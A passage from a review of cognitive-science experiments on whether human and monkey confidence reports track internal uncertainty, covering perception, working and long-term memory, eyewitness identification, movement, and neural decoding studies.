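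The table shows how far the criteria moved between the hardest and easiest conditions, both in units of evidence and as log odds. The score is the difference between a criterion's values in the two conditions divided by their sum, so 0 means no movement. A criterion that moved from 0.5 to 2, as in the example above, would score 0.6.

| Experiment | What people knew about the difficulty | Movement in evidence | Movement in log odds |
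|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only what they could see | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| 2 | A cue announced it before each trial | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| 3 | It stayed the same for 120 trials, with feedback after each one | 0.19 | 0.51 |

If someone were reporting the probability of being correct, their criteria would show the opposite pattern, moving a lot in evidence and not at all in log odds. Xue and colleagues also fitted eight pairs of models to the data from each experiment. The models in each pair differed only in whether the criteria were fixed in evidence or in probability. The model with criteria fixed in evidence fitted better in every pair in all three experiments.

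These results are a problem for the Bayesian hypothesis because the task was about as simple as such a task can be. In the second and third experiments, people had practised each difficulty level with feedback and knew which level they were facing. Even so, the same stated confidence, such as 80%, corresponded to a higher probability of being correct on easy trials than on hard ones.

A defender of the hypothesis could reply that people didn't believe the cues, or had private reasons to avoid very high ratings on easy trials. Xue and colleagues think both explanations are unlikely, and warn that a theory can explain anything if its defenders are free enough to assume such beliefs and motives. They also distinguish the strict hypothesis, the only one their results challenge, from the broader idea that people make the best decisions they can within their limits.

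The defender can also point to practice. Xue and colleagues split the third experiment into halves and found that movement in evidence rose from 0.24 in the first half to 0.47 in the second, while movement in log odds fell from 0.77 to 0.52. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people barely adjust mainly when they are new to the task. Some other results look Bayesian. *Human visual motion perception shows hallmarks of Bayesian structural inference* reports that when people judged which of four structures lay behind a moving display, their confidence rose with the confidence that a Bayesian model predicted. This support is limited, because many non-Bayesian rules would also make confidence rise with that prediction.

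Xue and colleagues' result bears on whether confidence reflects internal uncertainty, but its interpretation depends on a modelling assumption. They assumed that higher contrast moves the average evidence for left and right further apart while the noise stays the same. Suppose instead that the averages stay at +1 and −1 and that contrast changes the noise. A d′ of 2 then means a noise of 1, and a d′ of 0.5 means a noise of 4. A confidence criterion that stays at 1 in units of noise moves from 1 to 4 on the original scale, so the person demands four times as much evidence when the noise is four times as large. A Bayesian observer would have to demand sixteen times as much, moving the criterion from 0.5 to 8.

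The same data therefore fit both someone who ignores the difficulty and someone who divides the evidence by its noise, as in the CASANDRE model. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't distinguish the two. If the second account is right, their findings agree well with Adler and Ma's, because people use their uncertainty but not in the way that would give the probability of being correct.

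### Confidence in a biased decision

The boundary a person uses may not be the true one. In *Perceptual confidence judgments reflect self-consistency*, Caziot and Mamassian (2021) shifted people's boundaries to see whether confidence would shift too. Sixteen people judged whether a grating tilted left or right and whether a patch was red or green, then picked the decision they felt more confident about. Because they compared two decisions, it didn't matter how strictly each person would have used a rating scale.

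In the first experiment, people saw a strongly tilted grating for half a second before the one they had to judge. After a grating tilted to the left, an upright one looks tilted to the right. The boundary between "left" and "right" choices shifted by an average of 0.80 in units of each person's noise, and the point of lowest confidence shifted by 0.89. The two shifts did not differ significantly. If the boundary has moved by 0.80, a grating tilted 0.4 units to the left looks tilted 0.4 units to the right. People will call it "right" about two-thirds of the time and be just as confident as if it really tilted 0.4 units to the right.

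The second experiment used expectations to create a bias, showing mostly left-tilted gratings in some blocks and mostly right-tilted ones in others. Choices shifted by 0.62 and confidence by 0.57. The equivalent manipulation of colour shifted neither people's choices nor their confidence. In both experiments, confidence depended on the stimulus's distance from the person's own boundary, while its distance from the true boundary had no detectable effect. However, Caziot and Mamassian note that expectations did not always shift confidence in an earlier study.

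Like Boundy-Singer and colleagues, Caziot and Mamassian conclude that confidence estimates self-consistency, the chance of giving the same answer again, rather than correctness. But people might still be trying to estimate whether they are correct. Someone who doesn't know that their boundary has moved will calculate the probability of being correct from the wrong boundary and arrive at the same confidence as someone estimating self-consistency. A better test would use people who know about their bias but can't correct it. Caziot and Mamassian mention that people remain confident in what they see in a visual illusion even after they measure it with a ruler and find they were wrong, but their experiments didn't test this.

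This somewhat supports using confidence to infer internal uncertainty, because the reports seem to depend on how far the evidence lies from the person's own boundary relative to their noise, and both are internal quantities. Scoring confidence against the right answers can therefore underestimate how well it reflects internal uncertainty. When Caziot and Mamassian simulated a biased observer, confidence had a lower AUROC when scored against correctness than when scored against self-consistency.

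### Underestimated noise in hearing

People may also be wrong about how noisy their senses are. In *Humans use underestimates of auditory spatial and temporal uncertainty for perceptual inference*, Hong, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared the noise in people's hearing with the noise they seemed to assume when making decisions. Thirteen people judged where sounds came from, with and without flashes of light. They also judged whether the sound or the flash came first, and whether the two had the same source.

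Researchers can estimate the actual noise in a person's hearing partly from the scatter of their answers, but they have to infer the noise the person assumes from how much weight the person gives to what they heard. Suppose someone expects sounds to come from straight ahead, with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, and hears one at 12 degrees to the right. They should place the sound at about 9 degrees if they assume that their hearing has a noise of 5.5 degrees, and at nearly 12 if they assume 1.5.

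These figures are close to those Hong and colleagues found. For sounds without flashes, the median actual noise was 5.45 degrees and the median assumed noise was 1.46. With flashes, they were 15.58 and 7.18 degrees. For the relative timing of sounds and flashes, they were 158 and 75 milliseconds. A model in which people made wrong assumptions about both location and timing fitted best for 11 of the 13 people, and a model with one wrong assumption fitted best for the other two.

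Hong and colleagues didn't ask for confidence ratings, but if confidence relies on the same assumptions, it should be much too high. If all locations are equally likely beforehand and the noise is 5.45 degrees, a sound heard 2 degrees to the right of the boundary has a 64% probability of being on the right. Someone who assumes a noise of 1.46 degrees would estimate 91%. Their confidence could still fall whenever their hearing got worse, so it could track their uncertainty despite being badly calibrated.

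The estimates also depend on the rest of the model. Someone might place the sound at 12 degrees because they don't strongly expect sounds to come from straight ahead, or because they hear everything slightly too far to the right. Hong and colleagues fitted all the tasks together to limit these alternative explanations. They assumed that people judge their visual noise accurately, so the experiment doesn't show that people judge their auditory noise less accurately than their visual noise.

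### Confidence leak

Confidence in one decision can also affect confidence in the next. Rahnev, Koizumi and colleagues (2015), in *Confidence Leak in Perceptual Decision Making*, showed 26 people 40 letters, each an X or an O and either red or blue. People judged which letter was more common and rated their confidence, then did the same for colour. The two answers were unrelated, but the two confidence ratings had an average correlation of 0.23. The effect is modest, as one rating accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other, but the correlation was positive in 25 of the 26 people.

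The correlation between confidence in the two tasks does not seem to come from lapses of attention. If it did, the ratings would be responding to real changes in internal uncertainty, because a lapse makes both decisions noisier. But sensitivity on the colour task was about the same after correct and incorrect letter judgements (d′ of 1.69 and 1.62). More convincingly, people were more confident about the letters in blocks where the colour task was easy, although their accuracy on the letters was no higher. The correlation also appeared when people could not simply press the same key twice. In a second experiment, 18 people reported confidence in one task with a slider and in the other by choosing whether to opt out, and the correlation was 0.26.

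These results are evidence that confidence reports don't depend only on sensory uncertainty, because a judgement about letters shifted reported confidence about colours without detectably changing how well people saw the colours. Rahnev and colleagues nevertheless offer a partly Bayesian explanation. Viewing conditions usually change slowly, so high confidence a moment ago suggests that the signal is good now. Their model therefore lowers the confidence criteria after a confident decision. For example, a rating 1.5 points above the person's average might raise the expected d′ by 35%, and the model would then divide the criteria by 1.35.

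If this explanation is right, the leak occurs in the person's estimate of their uncertainty, and outside the laboratory it could even make that estimate more accurate. The explanation doesn't fit easily with Xue and colleagues' finding, because it requires people to make an adjustment that they largely failed to make when a cue indicated the difficulty. But the leak is small, so a small adjustment might be enough to produce it.

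### Uncertainty as a fitted number

None of these experiments measured anyone's internal uncertainty. Barthelmé and Mamassian calculated the ambiguity of each image from its pixels. Hong and colleagues estimated both actual and assumed noise by fitting a model to people's responses, and Adler and Ma fitted the noise as a function of contrast or elongation.

Adler and Ma estimated each person's noise from their category choices in the first task and used it to predict choices and ratings in the second. The linear model, which uses the noise, still beat the model that ignores it by 5,016 points, so the estimates are not arbitrary. But the estimate is the same for every trial at a given contrast. If a person perceived one grating poorly and an identical one well, the model would assign the same noise to both, so it can't show whether the person's confidence reflected the difference.

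Suppose someone sees the same grating twice and answers "left" both times, but rates their confidence 4 the first time and 2 the second. The evidence may have fallen closer to the boundary between left and right on the second trial. The person may have judged their evidence to be noisier, rightly or wrongly. Or they may have become stricter about what counts as a 4, perhaps because the previous decision was hard. All three explanations fit the choices and ratings on those two trials, so telling them apart requires some measurement other than the person's responses.

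## Behavioural experiments on memory and movement

Experiments on memory and movement often ask for an estimate instead of a choice between two options. If someone picks out a remembered colour on a colour wheel, their error can be measured in degrees, which gives more information about their memory than a right or wrong answer would. Confidence in such an estimate is also nearly the same as internal uncertainty.

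### Betting on a remembered colour

Honig, Ma and Fougnie (2020), in *Humans incorporate trial-to-trial working memory uncertainty into rewarded decisions*, showed 12 people four coloured dots for a tenth of a second. One second later, people used a colour wheel to reproduce the colour of one randomly chosen dot. They then drew an arc centred on their answer, and won points if it covered the true colour. The points available fell linearly from 100 for the narrowest arc to 0 for one that covered the whole wheel.

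The arc that earns the most points on average depends on how precise the memory is. If a person's errors follow a normal distribution, the best arc extends about 31 degrees to each side when the standard deviation is 15 degrees, and about 49 degrees when it is 30.

People drew wider arcs when their answers were further off. In the sessions where all colours were equally common, the correlation between the width of the arc and the size of the error averaged 0.31. Even perfect knowledge of one's own uncertainty wouldn't produce a high correlation, because a vague memory sometimes gives an accurate answer by luck. If someone's errors had a standard deviation of 15 degrees on half the trials and 30 on the other half, and they always knew which kind of trial it was, the correlation between their arcs and their errors would still be only about 0.35.

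The number of dots, the viewing time and the delay never changed, so people couldn't use them to judge how good their memory was. The colours did change, and someone who knows they remember pinks badly could draw a wide arc whenever they see pink. Honig and colleagues simulated how large a correlation such rules could produce. A rule based on the dot's colour produced a correlation of about 0.01, and rules based on the spread of colours in the display or the similarity of the nearest other colour produced little more. The arcs therefore mostly followed variation inside the person. This is better evidence that people track their own uncertainty than an experiment that varies the visible quality of the image would provide.

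A more modest explanation is that people can tell only whether they missed the display altogether, for example because they blinked. Mixing such trials with normal ones would also make wide arcs go with large errors. Honig and colleagues compared this model with one in which people know the precision of their memory on every trial. The second model predicted the data better, by an average of 7.8 points of log-likelihood per person (95% interval 1.6 to 15.1). It also beat a model in which people can only sort their memories into two grades, by 9.1 points. These margins aren't large, and they didn't test models in which people's knowledge is finer than two grades but still incomplete.

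In two further sessions, some colours were more common than others. People should then lean towards the common colours when their memory of a dot is vague, and ignore how common the colours are when it is clear. Their answers shifted towards the most common colour by 3.1 degrees on average, and shifted further when they went on to draw a wide arc. The correlation between the shift and the arc's width was only 0.08, but it suggests that the same uncertainty affected both the answer and the arc. If so, people don't work out their uncertainty only when an experimenter asks them to report it. However, a model in which people relied on the common colours only when they had no memory of the dot fitted the data almost as well, and different people may have used different strategies.

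### One faint grating

With four dots to remember, much of the variation could come from how people divided their attention. *A signature of neural coding at human perceptual limits* (Bays, 2016) used a single grating, so it mainly tests perception. Eight people saw the grating for a tenth of a second, turned a bar to match its orientation a second later, and rated their confidence from 0% to 100%. The contrast was half, one, two or four times the level at which each person could just detect a grating.

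Bays calculated how well confidence predicted the size of the error within each level of contrast, so the results cannot be explained by participants simply giving fainter patches lower ratings. Confidence accounted for 17% of the variation in error at the detection threshold, 7% at twice the threshold and 5% at four times the threshold. At half the threshold it accounted for 3%, which was not significant.

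A natural explanation for the peak is that precision varies most at the threshold. In a simple model that Bays fitted to the errors, people saw the grating on 59% of trials at the threshold, 5% at half the threshold and 98% at four times the threshold. When nearly every trial is a guess, or nearly every trial is clear, uncertainty varies little, so confidence has little variation to follow. A weak correlation between confidence and error may therefore come from steady uncertainty or from poor insight.

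Bays also simulated how the brain could judge its own precision. In his model, each neuron prefers a certain orientation, and its number of spikes (the electrical pulses that neurons send) varies by chance. An estimate based on more spikes is usually more precise. An ideal observer would calculate the precision of each estimate, but counting all the spikes, which would be easy for the brain, reproduced the relationship between people's confidence and their precision equally well. Bays warns that counting may fail when the image contains several orientations, since a cluttered image could produce many spikes and a poor estimate. The neurons were also simulated, and recordings from the brain can test more directly whether neural activity carries information about precision.

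### Changing a memory after the stimulus has gone

Correlations can't show how confidence would change if the memory itself changed. *Confidence and insight into working memories are shaped by attention* comes closer to showing this by using cues that appear after the items have disappeared. It reports that directing attention to one of the remembered items improved both people's memory for that item and their confidence judgements. The cue couldn't have changed what people saw, because the items were already gone.

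People can see the cue, though, and may expect it to help. That expectation would raise their confidence even if they had no access to the memory. In the same experiments, people who received feedback on the accuracy of their confidence used it to update their beliefs over time, so learned expectations seem to play a part. *Looking inwards and back* (2016) describes experiments designed to remove misleading cues, such as beliefs about which things are memorable, and concludes that people can still monitor the state of what they hold in short-term memory.

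### Confidence in long-term memory as an inference

People can use many more cues when they judge their long-term memory. The psychologist Asher Koriat argues in *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study* (1997) that people cannot directly perceive how strong a memory is. They infer it from cues such as how easily they take in the material, how hard it looks and how they have studied it. When people answer questions, they also use how easily an answer comes to mind as a cue.

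These cues are often reliable. Well-learned facts usually come to mind quickly, so someone who relies on ease of retrieval will be more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones. A person who could inspect the strength of a memory directly would show the same correlation. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers need cases in which a cue is misleading.

Some questions mislead most people. If "Sydney" comes to mind immediately when someone tries to name the capital of Australia, they may be very sure of a wrong answer. In *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (2008), Koriat found that confidence followed the popularity of an answer, so when most people chose the wrong answer, they were more confident than those who chose the right one. This rules out direct access to whether an answer is correct. It doesn't rule out direct access to the strength of a memory, because the link between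 Australia and Sydney may be stronger in people's minds than the link between Australia and Canberra.

In *Memory Predictions Are Influenced by Perceptual Information* (2008), Rhodes and Castel asked people to study words in 18-point or 48-point type and predict how likely they were to recall each one later. People gave higher predictions for the words in large type but recalled them no better. They may have found large print easier to read and mistaken this for ease of learning, or they may have believed that large print is memorable. Either way, something other than the strength of the memory changed their predictions.

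This contradicts exclusive dependence but is compatible with tracking. Someone could add a few points to every prediction for a word in large type and still correctly predict that they will forget the words they paid less attention to.

### Eyewitnesses

Police and courts have to decide how much weight to give a witness's confidence. In *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (2017), Wixted and Wells reviewed laboratory studies and police records and concluded that confidence is informative if the police use good procedures. The line-up should contain only one suspect, who shouldn't stand out. The officer running it shouldn't know who the suspect is, and should tell the witness that the culprit may not be present. The witness should state their confidence immediately, at the first test of their memory. Under these conditions, high-confidence identifications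 are very accurate and low-confidence ones are much less so.

This finding is useful to courts, but it is weaker evidence about access to internal uncertainty than the experiments on remembered colours. Witnesses differ in how far away they stood, how long they saw the culprit and how good the light was. A witness who says "I only saw him for a second, so I'm not sure" will tend to have lower confidence and a poorer memory, even without having inspected the memory. Confidence can therefore predict accuracy, which is what matters to a court, whether witnesses inspect their memories or judge from the viewing conditions.

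Feedback after an identification can change a witness's confidence report. In *"Good, You Identified the Suspect"* (1998), Wells and Bradfield showed people a security video and asked them to identify the gunman from a set of photographs that didn't include him. All 352 people picked someone, so all of them were wrong. Wells and Bradfield then told some that they had identified the suspect, told others that the suspect was someone else, and gave the rest no feedback. People who had received the confirming feedback later remembered being more certain when they chose, and having a better view of the gunman, than the others did.

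The feedback came after the identification, so it couldn't have affected how uncertain the person was when they chose. It would have been reasonable evidence of whether they were right, but not of how certain they had felt earlier. Asking people about their certainty before giving the feedback reduced its effect. One explanation is that people who haven't yet judged their confidence have no earlier judgement to remember, so they construct one from whatever they know when asked. A witness's confidence at trial can therefore reflect events long after the crime, even if their first report was a good guide to their memory.

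### Knowing how well one is moving

When people judge their own movements, they may use two kinds of cue. Before throwing a dart, a person knows how far away the board is and how well they usually throw. Afterwards, they also know how the throw felt. They need this second kind of cue to tell that one throw went worse than another from the same spot.

Locke, Mamassian and Landy (2020), in *Performance monitoring for sensorimotor confidence*, studied confidence with a tracking task. Thirteen people used a mouse to follow an invisible target for ten seconds, inferring its position from a flickering cloud of dots around it. They then said whether they had done better or worse than their average. The spread of the cloud varied in one session and the steadiness of the target's speed in the other.

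The AUROC was 0.68 in both sessions, so a trial rated "better" had a 68% chance of having a smaller error than one rated "worse". Participants could have achieved some of this accuracy by knowing that a wide cloud makes the task harder. In a second experiment, Locke and colleagues removed such cues to difficulty by keeping both the spread and the steadiness fixed. The AUROC for seven new people was again 0.68.

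People's judgements depended more on errors near the end of a trial than on earlier ones, which is further evidence that they were monitoring their performance. Someone who judged only by the difficulty of the trial would have had no reason to give the last few seconds more weight. Someone who remembered all their errors perfectly would have given about equal weight to all those made after the first two seconds. The pattern persisted in the second experiment, where trials lasted 6, 10 or 14 seconds in an unpredictable order, so it doesn't seem to arise because people only pay attention just before the judgement. Locke and colleagues think it more likely that people gradually lose track of earlier errors.

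However, people could see the cursor throughout, so they may have judged their tracking by watching its visible error, as an onlooker could. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about whether they could sense the precision of their own movements.

### Reaching with an unseen hand

Fassold, Locke and Landy (2023), in *Feeling lucky?*, removed this source of information. Sixteen people reached for a target while a mirror hid their hand. After two of every three reaches, they saw where they had landed. After the third, they got no feedback and instead set the size of a circle centred on the target. They won points if the circle enclosed the spot where they had landed, and smaller circles earned more points.

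In an earlier task, people pointed to where they thought their unseen hand had landed. Fassold and colleagues used this to estimate how widely each person's reaches scattered and how noisy their sense of their hand's position was. The reaches had an average standard deviation of about 23 millimetres, compared with about 42 millimetres for the noise in sensed position.

Someone who combines both kinds of cue should give more weight to the more reliable one. Suppose a person with these average values feels that their hand landed 40 millimetres from the target, but knows that they rarely miss by that much and that the feeling is often wrong. Weighting each source by the inverse of its squared noise, they should estimate the distance at only about 9 millimetres. If the feeling were as precise as the reaches, the estimate should be 20 millimetres.

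Fassold and colleagues fitted three models to the circles. Five people seemed to combine the two kinds of cue in roughly this way, and one seemed to use only the feeling. The other ten best fitted a model in which people ignore the feeling and aim for the same circle size on every trial, with only random variation. Only half of the 16 people showed a significant correlation between circle size and error size.

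The ten who ignored the feeling resemble the person who says "70%" after every answer. They may have known their average precision, and people's circles contained 75% of the landing points overall. But they also saw the results of two-thirds of their reaches, so they could have learned the right circle size from that feedback without sensing their own precision. The circles also didn't show which individual reaches had gone badly, since they were nearly always too small when a reach missed by more than 40 millimetres.

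These people may have had access to the position of their hand without using it. In most cases, their sense of its position was much noisier than their reaches, so using it would have gained them little. In a simulation where felt position had a noise of 45 millimetres, a person who ignored it earned 90% of the points available to someone who used it ideally. With a noise of 20 millimetres, the figure was 82%. People also had to move their hand back before setting the circle, so they relied on a memory of where it had been, which may have made their sense of its position even less reliable.

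A mismatch between what people see and what they do can also affect confidence. In the reaching task in *Implicit adaptation's effect on sensorimotor and motor confidence*, the visual feedback didn't match the direction of the reach, and people adapted to it without intending to. The paper reports lower confidence even when people judged their awareness of the movement, where the distance from the target didn't matter. The mismatch may have made the position of the hand harder to feel, in which case the lower confidence was appropriate. Or people may have noticed that something was wrong and become less sure of everything.

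### Actions as evidence about what one saw

Movement can also affect confidence in a decision about something other than the movement. People often take longer over difficult decisions, so they could use their slowness as a sign that they might be wrong. In *Choice Certainty Is Informed by Both Evidence and Decision Time* (2014), Kiani, Corthell and Shadlen asked people to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving and report their choice and certainty at the same time. People were less certain after slower decisions, even when the motion was equally strong. They were also less certain when a change to the stimulus made their decisions slower but not less accurate.

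Using time in this way is sensible if the strength of the motion varies and people don't know how strong it is on a given trial. For example, evidence might accumulate until it reaches a total of 1.5 in favour of one direction. Its average rate varies across trials around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 per second, and the noise accumulated over the first second also has a standard deviation of 1. If the total reaches 1.5 after half a second, the choice has an 89% chance of being correct. If it takes three seconds, the motion was probably weak and the chance is only 77%, although the amount of evidence is the same. An ideal estimate of confidence here therefore includes decision time, which misleads people only when something other than weak evidence slows them down.

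Gajdos and colleagues, in *Revealing subthreshold motor contributions to perceptual confidence* (2019), found that people were more confident in a perceptual decision when slight muscle activity, too weak to count as a response, preceded their actual response. This activity might increase confidence directly, or both might reflect how ready the person was to respond. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because the experimenters observed the muscle activity and didn't produce it.

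In *Sensorimotor conflicts alter metacognitive and action monitoring*, Faivre, Vuillaume and colleagues created conflicts between people's movements and sensations during a perceptual task. The conflicts made people's confidence a worse guide to whether they were right, and a second experiment replicated the effect. This agrees with the second-order account, in which people use information about their own actions to evaluate their decisions. But an odd sensation is also distracting, and distraction alone might make people rate their confidence less carefully.

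### When people use the signal and when they use cues

Confidence looks most like access to an internal signal in short-term memory and most like inference in long-term memory. Some of this contrast comes from the design of the experiments. Honig and colleagues kept the display as constant as they could, so differences in confidence could reflect little except changes inside the person. Rhodes and Castel varied a cue that had no detectable effect on memory, so any effect on confidence had to come from the cue. Neither design measures how people weigh a cue against an internal signal when both are available and informative.

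The questions also differ. Someone drawing an arc around a colour is judging a current memory. Someone predicting whether they will recall a word next week is judging a memory that will have changed by then, so they have to infer the answer, perhaps from the memory's present state, rather than read it directly from an internal signal. *I remember it now, so I'll remember it later* tested this by asking people to memorise the colours of objects and predict how well they would remember them later, while varying how much they had to hold in short-term memory. Earlier work had found that this load affects the precision of short-term memory but not of long-term memory. The experiments indicate that the strength of the short-term memory guides people's predictions. People can therefore have access to a real internal signal and still be wrong, because they use it to judge something it doesn't predict.

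The reaching experiment is the most useful for seeing how people combine a direct signal with past experience, because it measured how noisy each person's sense of their hand's position was. People whose sense was about as precise as their reaches tended to use it, while those with a much noisier sense relied mostly on past experience. If the same holds for memory, a person might rely on the quality of the memory itself when it is easy to judge and on general beliefs when it isn't. The same person's results could then support direct access in one experiment and inference in another.

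Some preliminary evidence suggests that people judge different kinds of memory in a similar way. A conference abstract, *Evidence for a Domain-General Metacognitive Ability for Visual Working Memory*, reports results from the first 49 of 84 planned participants, who rated their confidence in both short-term and long-term visual memories. A single factor accounted for more than half of the variation between people in how closely their confidence followed the quality of their memories. People may assess both kinds of memory with the same mechanism. Alternatively, some people may use rating scales more carefully than others, which would improve their scores for both kinds of memory whatever their confidence was based on.

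## Neural recordings of uncertainty and confidence

In behavioural experiments, researchers infer a person's internal uncertainty from the person's answers. Brain recordings give them a separate measurement from the same trial to compare with the confidence report. The comparison helps only if the recorded activity represents uncertainty. Showing this is harder than showing that activity represents the tilt of a grating, because experimenters can set the tilt but not a person's uncertainty about it.

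### Four criteria

Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2023), in *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*, use four criteria to judge claims that neural activity represents uncertainty. Suppose some neurons fire less when a grating is fainter. Their activity is *sensitive* to uncertainty because it changes as people become less sure of its tilt. It is *specific* to uncertainty, rather than only to contrast, if it still varies with uncertainty when contrast stays fixed. It is *invariant* if, at a given level of uncertainty, it doesn't change with irrelevant features, such as whether the person is judging shape or colour. It is *functional* if it affects behaviour, for example by changing a confidence rating.

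Functionality in this sense is close to what this report calls causal dependence. But Walker and colleagues note that researchers often test the criteria with correlations, so a study can meet the criterion for functionality without showing that the neural activity affects the subject's report.

Walker and colleagues also distinguish two ways of looking for uncertainty. In the correlational approach, researchers look for brain activity that varies with an outside estimate of uncertainty. Vilares and colleagues, for example, showed people clouds of dots and asked them to judge the centre the dots came from. Activity in early visual cortex was higher when the dots were more widely spread. This is good evidence that the activity is sensitive to uncertainty, but it is less clear that it is specific to it, because a wide cloud also looks different from a narrow one.

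The code-driven approach starts from an assumption about how neurons represent the stimulus, such as the orientation of a grating. Researchers use this assumption to calculate how much uncertainty about the orientation remains given the activity on a particular trial, so they can measure changes in uncertainty even when the stimulus stays the same. The approach is also easier to prove wrong than a search through the whole brain, because one calculated number has to match behaviour, whereas the search succeeds if activity in any region does. However, it would miss a region that specialised in uncertainty and carried no information about the stimulus.

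### A probability distribution from visual cortex

*Subjective confidence reflects representation of Bayesian probability in cortex* (Geurts, Cooke and colleagues, 2022) used the code-driven approach with 32 people in a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner. On each trial, people saw a grating for 1.5 seconds. After a six-second pause, they rotated a bar to match the grating's orientation and then rated their confidence on a continuous scale. The experimenters added no noise to the gratings, so differences in confidence between two showings of the same orientation probably came from within the person.

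The scanner measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Each voxel contains a very large number of neurons, but many voxels respond slightly more to some orientations than to others. From training trials, the decoder estimates each voxel's average response to each orientation and how responses vary around that average. On a new trial, it calculates how probable the observed pattern would be under every possible orientation, then applies Bayes' rule to get a probability distribution over orientations. The standard deviation of this distribution is the decoded uncertainty.

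The width of the distribution can change while the best guess stays the same. For example, suppose one group of voxels responds 1 unit above its average to vertical gratings and 1 unit below it to horizontal ones. A second group responds 1 unit above its average to one diagonal and 1 unit below it to the other, and each group has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the first group is 2 units above average and the second is at its average, the decoder gives vertical a probability of 78%, each diagonal 10% and horizontal 1%. If the first group is only half a unit above average, vertical is still the best guess, but its probability falls to 39%, with 24% for each diagonal and 14% for horizontal.

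The decoder recovered orientation fairly well from the early visual areas V1 to V3, with a correlation of 0.60 between decoded and true orientation. If the width of the decoded distribution reflects uncertainty in people's vision, their answers should be more scattered on trials with a wide distribution. Geurts and colleagues found this, but the correlation was only 0.13, and 0.10 after they controlled for orientation (p = 0.047). A weak correlation is expected because scanner noise also widens the distribution, so much of the decoded uncertainty is unrelated to the person's vision.

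*Motion direction is represented as a bimodal probability distribution* gives firmer support for the method. It applied a similar analysis to moving stimuli and found that decoded uncertainty predicted how variable people's answers were, even after accounting for differences between stimuli. The Bayes factor was 157, meaning the data were 157 times as probable with this relationship as without it. Head movement, eye position and the overall level of activity could not explain the result.

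Geurts and colleagues found that people reported higher confidence when the decoded distribution was narrower. People see diagonal gratings less precisely and may know it, but the relationship remained after the researchers removed the effect of orientation. Confidence didn't correlate with average activity in visual cortex, with blinks or with eye position, so people don't seem to have based it on noticing that they had looked away or that their mind had wandered.

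This is direct evidence that confidence tracks uncertainty, which behaviour alone can't provide, because the decoder measured uncertainty without using the confidence ratings. It is weaker evidence that the brain itself uses a probability distribution. The decoder calculated the distribution, and a brain that kept only a rough index of precision would produce the same correlation. The study also can't show how the brain turns uncertainty into confidence, because the task asked for an estimate, and in such tasks the two almost coincide.

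### Choice and confidence in monkey visual cortex

To see how confidence in a choice relates to sensory activity, researchers need recordings from a task in which the two can differ. Boundy-Singer, Ziemba and Goris (2024), in *Sensory population activity reveals confidence computations in the primate visual system*, trained two macaque monkeys to judge whether a patch tilted clockwise or counterclockwise from vertical. The patch appeared for half a second, at high or low contrast. The monkey then reported both its choice and its confidence with a single eye movement to one of four targets. Left or right indicated the choice, and up or down indicated high or low confidence.

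The monkeys could earn more liquid by judging their own accuracy well. A monkey climbed through four reward levels by answering correctly. At the top level, one of the monkeys received 0.64 ml for a correct answer with high confidence and, on average, about 0.12 ml less for a correct answer with low confidence. But an error with high confidence sent it back to the bottom level, where a correct answer earned 0.04 ml. It then needed seven correct answers to return to the top, and would earn about 3 ml less on the way than if it had stayed there. The monkeys evidently learned to report high confidence selectively, since their choices depended on tilt only about 40% as steeply when they reported low confidence as when they reported high confidence.

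While the monkeys did the task, electrodes recorded from V1, the first visual area where individual neurons signal orientation. Each session yielded between 8 and 46 units, with a median of 15. A unit is a single neuron or a few neurons whose signals the electrode can't separate, and Boundy-Singer and colleagues think most of their units were small clusters.

The first analysis used a linear decoder, which computes a weighted sum of the units' activity. The decoder learned to tell clockwise patches from counterclockwise ones without any information about the monkeys' answers. It was right on 69% of trials in the median session, and its answers matched the monkeys' choices more often than expected by chance. But its output was not correlated with the monkeys' confidence (median correlation −0.03).

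They then trained linear decoders and small neural networks with one hidden layer to predict the monkeys' choices and confidence reports. The training trials contained the same mix of confidence reports for both choices, so a decoder couldn't predict confidence by working out the choice. The linear decoders predicted 66.8% of choices correctly and the nonlinear ones 68.8%, which was not a significant difference. The nonlinear decoders were better at predicting confidence, at 65.6% against 61.8%, and their advantage in the typical session was 4 percentage points (p < 0.001).

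A hypothetical pair of neurons shows why confidence needs a nonlinear rule. One neuron prefers clockwise tilts and the other prefers counterclockwise tilts. They fire 8 and 2 spikes on a clearly clockwise trial, 2 and 8 on a clearly counterclockwise trial, and 5 and 5 on an ambiguous one. A weighted sum can separate clockwise from counterclockwise. But the ambiguous pattern is exactly halfway between the two clear ones, so any weighted sum gives it a score halfway between theirs and cannot score both clear patterns higher than the ambiguous one.

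Nonlinear decoders would have an advantage even if confidence were just the distance from the criterion, because distance ignores which side the evidence is on. Their advantage therefore doesn't show by itself that confidence takes account of uncertainty. The evidence that it does comes from the effects of contrast. When contrast is low, V1 neurons respond weakly and random background firing makes up more of the response, so activity favouring one tilt is less reliable. Boundy-Singer and colleagues fed the trained decoders artificial patterns in which they multiplied every unit's average response by the same factor. The share of "high confidence" outputs was a median of 38 percentage points higher when they doubled the responses than when they halved them.

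Part of this effect could also arise because stronger responses lie further from the boundary between the choices. But in the example session that Boundy-Singer and colleagues describe, stronger responses raised confidence at every orientation, including near vertical, where the evidence hardly favours either choice and a stronger response would add little distance. This fits the idea that the monkeys' confidence depended on both the evidence's distance from the boundary and its reliability, as in the CASANDRE model that the same researchers proposed earlier. The result would also fit if the monkeys had learned to trust high-contrast patches. A decoder cannot tell whether a strong V1 response signals reliable evidence or high contrast.

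Trials with an identical stimulus avoid this ambiguity. On these trials, the decoder's internal confidence variable predicted the monkeys' confidence reports slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 56%. The equivalent figure for choices was 54%. Both effects are small, as expected from a sample of about 15 units in an area with many millions of neurons, and both were larger in sessions where the recorded units carried more information about the stimulus.

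Boundy-Singer and colleagues also compared the internal variable they decoded for choice with the one they decoded for confidence. When the choice variable was further from its midpoint, the confidence variable was higher, even for the same stimulus. They conclude that the brain judges confidence by evaluating the same sensory activity it used for the choice. This supports accounts in which choice and confidence share evidence, although evidence from outside V1, which these recordings would miss, could also contribute.

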